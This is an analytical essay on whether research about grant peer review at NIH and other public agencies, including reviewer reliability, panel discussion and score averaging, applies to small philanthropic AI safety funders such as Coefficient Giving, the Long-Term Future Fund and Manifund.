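# Do findings about grant peer review at large public science agencies apply to philanthropic AI safety funders?

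## How agency panels and AI safety funders decide on grants

In grant peer review, specialists judge which research proposals deserve money. Large public science agencies rely on it, and most research on how well it works comes from them, especially the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for biomedical research. Researchers have given the same proposals to several sets of reviewers, run experiments on those reviewers, and tracked the results of funded projects.

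AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including human extinction. A small number of wealthy donors pay for much of it. The people who choose the grants tend to work alone or in very small groups, and they often know the applicants. Whether the findings about NIH can help judge or improve these funders' choices depends on how NIH and the funders each make decisions.

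### One application at NIH

NIH consists of separate institutes for cancer, infectious disease and so on, each with its own budget. Federal law requires peer review of research grant applications, and NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process* describes two levels. A panel of outside scientists, called a study section, judges scientific and technical merit. The advisory council of the institute that would fund the project then judges whether it fits the institute's mission.

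At least three members of the study section read the application closely. In a 2023 talk for applicants, NIH staff explained that each reader writes a critique of the application's strengths and weaknesses, scores it on several criteria and gives it an overall score for likely impact. A clinical trial application might get five to seven such readers. NIH keeps their assignments confidential.

The assigned readers submit preliminary scores before the panel meets. These scores often determine which applications the panel discusses, according to *Proposal Review NIH*, a University of Arizona guide for its own applicants. The panel usually doesn't discuss the weaker ones. According to *First-Level Peer Review*, an official guide archived in 2019, the full panel has about twenty members and meets three times a year for a day or two, typically three to four months after the application arrives.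 Anyone with a conflict of interest leaves the room. The primary reviewer presents the application and leads the discussion. The panel takes applications in order of preliminary score, which helps members calibrate their final scores.

Then every eligible member votes, including the many who were not assigned the application. According to the National Library of Medicine's *FAQ*, members vote privately from 1 (best) to 9, and NIH multiplies the average by ten. NIAID's *Grant stage indicator* adds that NIH first rounds the average to one decimal place, so 1.34 becomes 1.3 and then 13. For example, if twelve members voted 2 and eight voted 3, the average would be 2.4 and the application would score 24. If one of those eight had voted 9 instead, the score would be 27, three points worse on a scale from 10 to 90.

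For many applications, NIH also calculates a percentile, roughly the share of applications that got a better score from the same study section over the past year. This corrects for panels that score generously. The council then gives its advice, and the NIH institute's director makes the final decision. According to the *Washington Update* of FASEB, the biologists' federation, about half of the institutes used to fund by payline, a cut-off that an application's score ordinarily had to beat. A policy that took effect in January 2026 ended that practice and gave directors and staff more room to weigh other priorities (NIH, 2025).

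At NIH, "the number of reviewers" can mean three people who read an application closely, about twenty who vote on it, or one official who decides whether to fund it. Studies of NIH differ in which of these they examine, and this matters a lot when comparing NIH with a funder where one person does all three jobs.

### Program officers at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its program officers, who each know one field well, lead most of its grantmaking.

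Coefficient Giving's grants often begin without an application. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a staff member called the grant investigator usually finds a promising person or organization and arranges a conversation. If the investigator wants to continue, they write a short note to their manager or another senior colleague, who must agree before a full investigation begins. The investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. It covers the case for the work, the obstacles the potential grantee expects, and what they would do with more or less money.

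The investigator then writes a fuller case and discusses it with the people who can approve it, generally within a week or two and without further input from the grantee. After that, an outside partner, such as a foundation or a donor-advised fund, runs legal checks and formally makes the grant. More than 99.5% of the grants that got through the internal discussion have been paid, so Coefficient in effect makes the decision. A proposal that came in through an open call can skip the first note, and certain senior staff can spend small pools of money without the standard approval.

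The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity work wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the primary investigator. His example of the new speed is a $10 million grant to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation. At that point, an NIH applicant would still have had to wait about three months for the panel to meet.

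Having so few deciders is deliberate, and the policy is old. Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, wrote as the manager of Open Philanthropy's grant process that a larger group would hold the funder back, because every member would need to understand the case for each grant. An expert with years of context may see that a grant is good for reasons that would take weeks to explain. If five colleagues must agree, the grants that survive will be those with evidence that's easy to show. A March 2017 update to the post turned this into a rule of thumb, 50/40/10:

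- For at least 50% of a program officer's grantmaking, senior staff should understand the case and agree with it.
- For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more.
- The last 10% needed neither, only basic checks that a grant would not create risks for Open Philanthropy.

Coefficient's current account of its process keeps the discretionary pools but gives no percentages.

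Toner's argument is the best reason to doubt that findings about panels apply to AI safety funders. If she is right, adding reviewers has a drawback that studies of NIH would rarely detect, since NIH has no comparable applications decided by one well-informed person. But she offered the argument as a working belief, in a post that describes the whole approach as preliminary, and did not compare grants decided by one person with grants decided by several.

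### Fund managers at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants from 2017, many of them to individuals and new projects. Anyone could apply. It closed in August 2026. The clearest published account of how its managers worked is *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), a spin-off created by members of the LTFF team.

At this fund, one manager takes charge of each application as its principal investigator, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then read the application and the assessment and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average score clears a threshold, "likely set to between 2.5 and 3". Other reviewers check points the managers know less about, particularly charity law, and nearly all approved applications pass this review.

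Suppose the investigator gives +4 and three colleagues give +3, +3 and +1. The average is 2.75, which passes if the threshold is 2.5 but fails if it is 3. If one colleague had found the project harmful and given −2 instead of +3, the average would have been 1.5 and the application would have failed at either threshold. One dissenter among four moves the average far more than one among twenty. The scale allows negative scores because these managers think a bad grant can do real damage, for instance by speeding up AI progress.

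NIH's assigned reviewers submit preliminary scores before the discussion. At the ARM Fund, however, the other managers see the investigator's assessment before they score, so the four scores may not be fully independent.

In *Closing the LTFF*, the departing lead explained that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded, such as running organizations or researching AI safety, and a minority of it choosing grants. He also said the fund's track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement, which was his main reason for not handing the name to a new team. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, Zhang (2023) said the fund made about 250 grants in 2022, worth about $10 million in total, and a colleague in the same thread estimated the staff at 1.5 full-time equivalents. That comes to about eleven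 hours of staff time per grant, including time spent on rejected applications, assuming a working year of 1,800 hours.

### Regrantors at Manifund

Manifund is a platform founded in 2023 where applicants post their proposals in public. Any donor can fund a project directly or give to a regrantor, a person with a budget to award as grants. The regrantor reads a proposal, perhaps asks some questions, and decides alone, without a panel or a vote. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest of who funds the field, describes grants that can go through in days and run up to $500,000.

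One example from the bulletin is the Falcon Fund, led by the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch. It renewed its call for proposals in September 2026 with $500,000 to give, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and promised decisions within about a week. By then it had made five grants totaling $140,000.

### How large these funders are

The following figures come from the bulletin's edition of 1 November 2026, and its compiler calls many of them best guesses. The bulletin includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses software to combine part-time recommenders' valuations into grants, and BlueDot Impact, a training organization that began granting at scale in 2026.

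| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | 75 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | no figure | $200M | 18 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M | 10 |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 projects | $8M | 2 |
| LTFF, then its successor | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | 1 |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | almost none | $11M | 1 |

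Coefficient's row matters most, and it only roughly matches Coefficient's own statements. The $409 million is the sum of two public lists of grants, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, after $168 million in 2024. The 2025 figure is already more than the $324 million in its public AI list, so the list must be incomplete.

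The count of 232 grants is probably also too low. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the technical AI safety team alone gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, but the public list for the whole AI fund has 189 grants.

The $1 billion figure for 2026 seems right as an order of magnitude, but sources use it for different sets of grants. A Coefficient hiring post from May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, uses it for AI grants from Good Ventures alone. By September, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and had committed $352 million of it in August. The public lists lag far behind, with 88 grants worth $287 million for 2026 so far.

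Records of the LTFF's grants agree for 2025, showing 20 grants totaling $1,156,340, but differ on the total since the fund began. Its public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds, the organization that housed the LTFF, counts more than 820 worth just under $35 million. The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has one full-time head and started with about $1 million.

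Few people decide on grants at AI safety funders, and the funders usually make few grants, though one of them moves a billion dollars a year. By contrast, 27 UNIHTED, a group that campaigns for NIH, reports in *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)* that the agency handles over 80,000 applications a year with more than 25,000 volunteer reviewers. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI-focused grant teams, and its hiring post told candidates that a new grantmaker would likely move more than $30 million in the first year. The money is also becoming more concentrated. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, equals about 16% of a billion-dollar annual budget. BlueDot is an exception in the number of grants, having made 1,181 rapid grants by November 2026 at an average of just under $3,000.

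The number of grants limits what a funder can learn from its own results. Funders in this field expect a few big successes to make up for many failures. If one grant in twenty is such a success, a fund that makes 20 grants a year would see none in 36% of years through luck alone, so it could not tell whether a bad year was due to luck or bad judgment. With 232 grants, a fund would almost certainly see at least one success, but it would still expect only about twelve.

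### Who is hidden from whom

"Anonymous review" can mean hiding the reviewers from the applicant or hiding the applicant from the reviewers. NIH does the first, so that reviewers can criticize a powerful colleague without fear of retaliation. The second would stop a famous name or university from swaying the score, but it is rare among both agencies and AI safety funders. NIH's long-standing criteria, as NLM lists them, include the investigators and their environment, which reviewers can hardly score without knowing who is applying.

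AI safety funders rely much more on who the applicant is than agency panels do. The ARM Fund weighs track record. Toner went further and wrote that when a person or organization is strong enough, the funder shouldn't worry too much about whether the idea looks strong. Hiding applicants' names from reviewers would remove most of the evidence that such a funder uses. The decision-makers are mostly visible too. The investigator at Coefficient talks with the grantee in person, and Manifund operates in public, though two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders in 2026 were anonymous.

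Familiarity also makes conflicts of interest harder to handle. NIH sends the conflicted member out of the room and still has most of its panel, but if Coefficient Giving removed a conflicted grant investigator, it would lose the person who knows the most about the grant. In its conflict policy, Coefficient Giving acknowledges that investigators often have close ties to the grantees and other funders in their field, and it requires each investigator to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests.

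| | NIH | Coefficient Giving | LTFF (closed 2026) | Manifund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who judge one application | At least 3 readers, about 20 voters | Usually an investigator and one approver | One investigator, plus other managers who score | Often one regrantor |
| Reviewers hidden from applicants? | Yes | Investigator is known | The fund named its managers publicly | No |
| Applicants hidden from reviewers? | No | No | No | No |
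| Who decides | Institute director, after panel and council | Investigator with approver | Average of managers' scores | The regrantor or donor |
| Maturity of the field | Mostly established disciplines | Young and contested | Young and contested | Young and contested |
| Volume | Over 80,000 applications a year | 232 listed grants in 2025 | 20 grants in 2025, about 250 in 2022 | 144 projects in 2025 |
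| Answers to | Congress and the public, under statute | Good Ventures and other donors | Its donors and its host charity | Individual donors |

The factor in the last row can affect a decision before anyone scores a proposal. The LTFF's departing lead wrote that grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy created legal or reputational risk for the host charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and that over time he adjusted what he was willing to consider. A study of scores would not capture that adjustment or much of what Coefficient does. NIH panels rank the proposals that arrive, but Coefficient's staff also look for gaps in the field and recruit founders to fill them.

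### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

People often describe AI safety as "pre-paradigmatic", which bears on the table's entry on maturity. The idea comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a 1962 book by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm, in the sense used here, is an achievement that a whole research community takes as its model. Researchers use it to judge which problems are worth solving and what would count as a solution. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations and collect the facts that suit them. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton.

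Peer review is difficult in a field divided into schools of thought. Two competent reviewers may disagree because they belong to different schools, without either being mistaken. A funder that adds reviewers then learns which schools are on the panel, but maybe little about the proposal.

It is debatable whether AI safety still fits the description. Berger's letter suggests that technical work now does so only partly. He wrote that by early 2025 more capable AI systems had made experimental safety research easier, and that the main bottlenecks were now funding and talent rather than a lack of useful research paradigms. This implies that Coefficient had previously seen a shortage of paradigms as the main obstacle. However, this is a funder's view of what holds the field back, which is a weaker claim than saying that its researchers agree.

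There is plenty of evidence of disagreement within the field. Berger says in the same letter that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well and spreads its bets. The ARM Fund says its grantmakers hold a broad range of views on what the dangers are, when they might arise and how to reduce them. I don't know how much of the field is settled, but agreement may depend on the question. Specialists in one line of research can probably agree on whether an experiment is well designed, while people across the field disagree on whether its success would make anyone safer.

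### When a finding transfers

A finding about NIH peer review applies to an AI safety funder if the conditions that produced it also hold there. Checking this means identifying the mechanism behind the finding, the condition the mechanism needs, and the outcome the researchers measured, then looking for each at the AI safety funder.

An average of several scores is more reliable than one score because individual mistakes cancel out, provided they are at least partly independent. If four fund managers read the same forums, trust the same people and have all just read the investigator's assessment, they may make a shared error, which averaging would not remove. The same arithmetic applies at the ARM Fund and NIH, but the benefit could be much smaller at the ARM Fund.

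Even where the mechanism and condition behind a finding match, the outcome it measures may differ from the one an AI safety funder wants. If review scores predict how often other scientists cite the resulting papers, that helps the funder only to the extent that citations track reductions in the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. Coefficient doesn't even require written reports from most grantees. Its investigators usually check in with them about every six months.

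Some findings may reverse when funders can act alone. Suppose a panel of twenty scores two proposals, with 1 as the best vote. On the first, ten members vote 1 and ten vote 5, for a score of 30. On the second, everyone votes 2, for a score of 20. The panel prefers the second because averaging puts a proposal that divides its judges at a disadvantage. On Manifund, twenty regrantors with the same opinions could each decide alone, so the first proposal would need money from only one of the ten who think it outstanding.

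## How far reviewers agree, and what follows when there are only one to three

A second opinion on a grant is more useful if the two people would make different mistakes. Researchers gauge this with single-rater reliability, the correlation they would expect between two reviewers' scores of the same proposals. In the simplest model, it is also the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. At 0.2, a fifth of the variation comes from the proposals, and the rest depends on the reviewers, including how strict they are, what they know and how they interpret an ambiguous paragraph.

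High reliability wouldn't prove that the scores are right. If every reviewer just counted the applicant's publications, they would agree almost perfectly without judging the project. Low reliability is more informative, because a score that depends mostly on who reviews the proposal can't accurately measure anything about the proposal itself.

### Many reviewers for the same proposals

NIH keeps its panel meetings confidential, so researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran mock panels. For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), they recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and divided them into four panels. They used 25 real cancer research applications with the applicants' names changed. On each panel, three assigned reviewers wrote critiques and gave preliminary scores for each application the panel received, as they would at NIH.

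These reviewers barely agreed before the panels met. Krippendorff's alpha for their scores was 0.084, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A 2018 follow-up, also led by Pier, compared the scores and written critiques of 43 reviewers for 25 applications. Reviewers did not agree on scores, on strengths and weaknesses, or on how many weaknesses justified a given score. The estimated single-rater reliability was 0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. UW–Madison reported that once the weaker proposals were removed, the scores could not distinguish among those that remained.

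Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, analyzed scores from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, so each application had about 26 reviews. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of about 0.2, and that it takes 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. These estimates imply a reliability of about 0.08 for a single reviewer. Judgments of a project's significance were less reliable, requiring 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5.

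Reviewers agreed most about the investigator. The average of three scores on that criterion had a reliability of 0.29 or 0.35, depending on the method. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may provide little information about the project.

These results are less independent of one another than they look. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, list three studies under a single NIH award. One is the mock-panel study. Another is an experiment that varied applicants' apparent race and gender, and Forscher and colleagues almost certainly got their reviews from it. Both studies are also limited to projects that eventually got funded, because NIH's public database contains only funded grants and the researchers had to ask successful applicants for their proposals. Some of these applicants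 supplied an earlier version that NIH had turned down.

### Why agreement looks worse among good proposals

Reliability depends on how much proposals differ relative to how much reviewers disagree about each one, so it falls when the proposals are more alike, even if the reviewers judge them just as well. For example, two people guessing strangers' heights by eye would agree fairly well across a whole city, but their guesses would hardly correlate among people between 180 and 182 centimeters tall.

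In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) responded to the finding of no agreement. They analyzed preliminary scores for a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications from 2014 to 2016, including both good and bad ones. Reliability was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. The figures were almost the same, 0.37 and 0.64, for 72 applications reviewed through the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS).

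They then threw out the worst-scoring applications and estimated reliability again. When they kept less than about the top 70%, the estimate fell to zero in both datasets. They add that with two or three scores per application, the standard method can give exactly zero even when the true value is higher. In a shorter paper, *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee recommend that anyone who reports reliability for a selected group should at least call it "local".

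I think their demonstration overstates the drop for the Wisconsin studies. They sorted applications by the same scores they then analyzed, which reduces the differences between the averages. In the Wisconsin studies, other reviewers had selected the applications years earlier. As a rough calculation, suppose merit follows a bell curve, reliability is 0.34 in the full pool, and a study includes only the top 18%, the share Erosheva and colleagues give for the applications Pier used. If NIH had picked that 18% perfectly, reliability within it would be about 0.10. If NIH had picked it by averaging the scores of three ordinary reviewers, it would have included some weaker proposals, and reliability would be about 0.21. The interval in the 2018 study has an upper limit of 0.14. So the narrow pool explains most of the gap between zero and 0.34, but perhaps not all of it.

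The agreement figure a funder should use depends on whether it is screening out bad proposals or choosing among good ones. Reviewers agree much more about which proposals are bad than about which are good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether a proposal deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the top ones. Part of this gap arises because few scores were good enough for funding, so two reviewers could easily agree on "no" by chance. The gap still matters because a funder faces the same situation.

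A fund with an open application form, as the LTFF had, receives many proposals that anyone would reject, so the figure for the whole range of proposals is a fair guide to how well its managers filter them. Coefficient Giving's investigators mostly seek out promising people, so the candidates they consider are closer to the top of the pool, and two investigators judging independently would probably agree less often.

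### Larger datasets, including two foundations

Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, report single-rater reliabilities of 0.21 for the social sciences and humanities and 0.19 for the sciences at the Australian Research Council, a public agency that funds work across disciplines. Erosheva and colleagues list slightly lower values for the same agency, 0.15 and 0.17, for ratings of proposal quality. The agency had removed roughly the weakest fifth of applications before sending the rest to reviewers, so the reliabilities for the full pool might have been somewhat higher.

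*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest study, covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders: the national research council, a cancer charity and two foundations, Dam and the Kavli Trust. Single-rater reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. The funders would need between 8 and about 14 reviewers per application for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for "good", but they had between 3 and 5.

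| Reviews from | Proposals | Single-rater reliability | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock NIH panels, 2018 analysis | 25, all eventually funded | 0.00 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| NIH proposals reviewed again | 48, all eventually funded | about 0.08 (calculated) | Forscher and colleagues |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331, weakest removed | 0.19–0.21 | Guthrie and colleagues |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | Hesselberg and colleagues |
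| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| NIH, full range | 2,076 | 0.34 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| AIBS, full range | 72 | 0.37 | Erosheva and colleagues |

The Kavli Trust, a private foundation, looks more like an AI safety funder than anything else in the table. It had twelve reviewers and considered 297 applications over eight years. Its reviewers' reliability was 0.26, in the middle of the range. Dam, the other foundation, had about fifty reviewers and a reliability of 0.18. Neither private funding nor a small pool of regular reviewers seems to have made reviewers agree much more or less than they do at a public agency, although both foundations' applications were in medicine and health.

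There are exceptions. In *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) found very high agreement among the experts who assess proposals for these European Union research grants, even before they conferred. They suggest that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. That would fit the results at Dam, where reviewers' scores were the closest together of the four Norwegian funders but the least reliable. If reviewers give nearly every proposal a 5 out of 7, they agree, but their scores don't help a funder choose between proposals.

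### From one reviewer to three

A simple formula gives the gain from averaging when reviewers' mistakes are independent. Call the single-rater reliability r. In one reviewer's scores, merit accounts for r of the variance and error for the remaining 1 − r. If k reviewers score each proposal and the funder takes the average, merit still contributes r, but error contributes only (1 − r)/k. Merit's share of the total is then

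R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is known as the Spearman–Brown formula. These are its results for a pessimistic, a typical and an optimistic value of r.

| Reviewers | r = 0.08 | r = 0.20 | r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

In the middle column, the second reviewer adds 0.13, the third adds 0.10 and the fourth adds 0.07. The first few added reviewers bring the largest gains, which matters to funders that now have one or two people on each grant.

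Suppose one of two proposals is better by one standard deviation of merit, roughly the gap between an average proposal and one in the top sixth. If r is 0.2 and errors are normally distributed, a single reviewer would score the better proposal higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The average of three reviewers' scores would favor the better proposal 73% of the time, and the average of twelve 89%.

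The formula assumes that reviewers are interchangeable and judge the same material. That is roughly true of NIH's assigned readers, but not of a Coefficient Giving investigator, who has spent one to three months on a grant and talked to the people involved. Toner argues for small groups on the grounds that one well-informed person can see what a committee can't, which amounts to claiming that such an investigator has a much higher r than someone reading a document.

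According to the table, one investigator would need a reliability of 0.43 to match three ordinary reviewers at 0.2, and 0.50 to match four. This seems possible to me, but none of these studies measured anything like it. The nearest evidence is from the Norwegian data, where reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed about 6% less than ordinary panel members. That effect is small, but those reviewers were reading the application more thoroughly, not finding new information as an investigator would.

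Expertise doesn't obviously make reviewers agree more, either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than generalists, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. The specialists may have noticed problems that generalists missed and weighed them differently, or they may have received the harder applications. AI safety funders have tended to rely on people who work in the field, and this finding gives them little reason to expect two such people to agree.

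Correcting for harsh and generous graders would not help much either, even with four managers who score together all year. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable habits of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and that adjusting every reviewer's scores for strictness would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer responded to a particular application, which nobody can predict from that reviewer's record.

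### When reviewers make the same mistake

All of this depends on reviewers' errors being independent. Suppose that true merit accounts for 0.2 of the variance in scores, as before, shared error for another 0.2, and individual error for the remaining 0.6. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any funder. Reviewers might share an error because they all heard the same flattering talk about the project, or because they all assume that one approach to AI safety is hopeless.

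The shared error raises the correlation between two reviewers' scores from 0.2 to 0.4, but it makes their average score a worse measure of merit. In the average of three scores, merit and the shared error each contribute 0.2 to the variance, and individual error contributes 0.6/3, which is also 0.2. Merit therefore accounts for 33% of the variance, compared with 43% if merit contributed the same amount and all errors were independent. A funder that looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become twice as reliable.

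| Reviewers | Reliability the funder would calculate | Merit's share, with shared error | Merit's share, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

With twelve reviewers, the funder would calculate an excellent reliability of 0.89, even though merit would account for less than half of the variation in the average scores. Even with a hundred reviewers, merit's share would not exceed half, because averaging does not reduce the errors that reviewers share.

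This makes low agreement harder to interpret. If a fund replaced one of three like-minded managers with someone from a different school of thought, agreement would probably fall, but the fund's decisions might improve. Similarly, a funder with higher reliability than another may have better judges or just more similar ones.

### What discussion does

The Wisconsin panels offer some evidence about where shared error can come from. Each panel discussed the better half of its applications, for about 15 minutes each, and then everyone voted. Average agreement within panels (alpha) rose from 0.090 for the preliminary scores to 0.665 for the final ones. But agreement between panels fell from 0.231 to −0.052, so one panel's final score was no use for predicting another's.

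Two of the panels reviewed an application that the researchers called Molloy, and it had a preliminary average of 3.0 in both. Lower scores are better. In one panel, the three assigned readers each announced a final score of 4. The chair then said that the discussion had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. One after another, the readers changed their scores to 5. The application's final score was 50 in that panel and 30 in the other.

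Another application, Abel, scored 20, 29 and 50 in three panels, and the fourth panel did not discuss it. Carnes and Pier reported a correlation of −0.606 between agreement within panels and agreement across them. Each panel seems to have developed its own sense of what a score meant.

If discussion mostly uncovered real strengths and weaknesses, panels discussing the same application should have tended to uncover the same ones, and their scores should have moved closer together. The chair in the Molloy case may still have been right that his panel had found a flaw the other one missed. Discussion can bring out real information, and a panel that learned something would move away from panels that had not.

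The comparison between panels is also weak evidence. It covers 12 applications that more than one panel discussed, and the increase in spread was only borderline significant (p = 0.051). But an earlier Finnish experiment had a similar result. As Pier and colleagues describe it, two panels reviewed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland, and discussion did not make the reviewers' evaluations more reliable.

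*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. But a funder can't tell from reviewers' agreement at the end of a meeting whether the meeting helped.

The ARM Fund has no equivalent of NIH's preliminary scores, since its other managers read the investigator's assessment before scoring. If the investigator misjudged a project, three colleagues may repeat the mistake, and the average score would look like a consensus. Having managers write down a score before they open the assessment would take almost no extra work. It would take more work at Coefficient Giving, where the approver usually knows the grant only through the investigator's case for it and would need another source of information to form an independent view.

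### The little that exists on AI safety grants

The closest thing to a repeated review in AI safety is a small experiment reported in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022). Sempere asked six researchers whose judgment he trusted to estimate how valuable nine grants had turned out to be relative to one another. These were all the grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI, and they ranged from $100,000 to over $1.1 million.

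Each participant was meant to do this in two ways. The first was to compare pairs of grants in an app that turned the comparisons into a scale. The second was to sort the grants into groups, compare each grant with a reference grant in its group, and then compare the reference grants with a larger benchmark, a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They gave ranges they were 90% sure about.

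Sempere was surprised that the same person's two ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. For example, someone might value a grant at 10 to 100 units by one method and 500 to 1,000 by the other. Agency studies rarely check whether reviewers agree with themselves. If Sempere's result is typical, much of the disagreement between two grantmakers may arise because each is unsure and would have answered differently if asked in a different way, rather than because they belong to rival schools of thought.

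About a month later, most of the group discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. Their ranges now mostly overlapped. For one grant, all six ranges overlapped, but the narrowest ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000, which would overlap with nearly any other range. Another went below zero, so the person who gave it thought the grant might have done harm.

Sempere called the convergence a weak positive sign of accuracy and acknowledged that it could reflect social pressure. He suggested having a separate group value the same grants and comparing the results. The Wisconsin researchers made this kind of comparison with their four panels and found that agreement within a panel was a poor guide to whether different panels would agree. Sempere had only one group, so we can't tell whether its six members' estimates became more accurate or just more alike.

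His experiment differs from the agency studies in other ways that limit what we can conclude from it. Agency reviewers predict which projects will do well, while these participants looked back after four years, which should be easier. They were the organizer's friends and colleagues, or people his friends recommended, and they all received his written briefing, which included some of his opinions. One participant only read notes of the discussion, and another had used only one of the two methods. Every grant in the set had already won funding, so the narrow-pool problem applies here too.

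It may apply less strongly, however. Many participants thought that a single grant accounted for most of the value. One put 71% of the total on a $429,770 grant to Oxford for research on the global politics of AI, more than three times as much as on the next best grant. If grants differ that much, reviewers have bigger differences to find, and reliability could be higher than for a set of similar NIH projects. But these differences were visible only in hindsight, if at all, and a grantmaker in 2018 might have found all nine proposals reasonable.

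*Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, concerns a different kind of disagreement, over the relative value of things that money could buy. Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to compare these things using one extra technical researcher graduating from a training program such as MATS as the unit. He received 61 responses and excluded 11, most of them for failing a comprehension check. The median respondent considered one such researcher equal in value to $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker, but the answers varied widely, and Alexander advised against using them as more than a very rough starting point.

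The respondents put values on types of work and did not score any applications, so the survey can't yield a reliability figure. It does show that people disagree about how much one type of work is worth relative to another. By the median answers, improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about the same as 13 technical academics or 32.5 makers of good explanatory videos. One commenter thought this was absurdly low, since the US regulates all the leading labs. Another would probably have chosen the videos over the policy improvement. Alexander admitted that his definition of the five points was vague, so some of this disagreement may be about what they meant.

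Another commenter analyzed the responses and found that people who valued one kind of policy work tended to value other kinds, and the same was true of outreach and of technical research. We would expect this if grantmakers belong to loose camps. But Alexander compared respondents with policy experience to those with technical experience and found no difference worth reporting, so the camps, if they exist, don't simply match professional background.

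### Whether an unsettled field must agree less

In the Australian data, reviewers in the humanities and social sciences agreed about as much as those in the natural sciences, with reliabilities of 0.21 and 0.19. This is a reason to doubt that reviewers in AI safety agree less than reviewers in medicine or physics because the field has no shared paradigm. The same reasoning predicts less agreement in the humanities and social sciences than in the natural sciences.

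The sociologist Stephen Cole offered an explanation for this sort of result in a 1983 article on the supposed hierarchy of the sciences. He distinguished a field's core, the small body of knowledge that everyone accepts, from its research frontier, where new work appears. Physics has a much larger core than sociology, but Cole found no systematic difference between fields in how much scientists agree at the frontier. Grant proposals are about the frontier by definition. A physicist can be certain about thermodynamics and still not know which of two proposed experiments will succeed.

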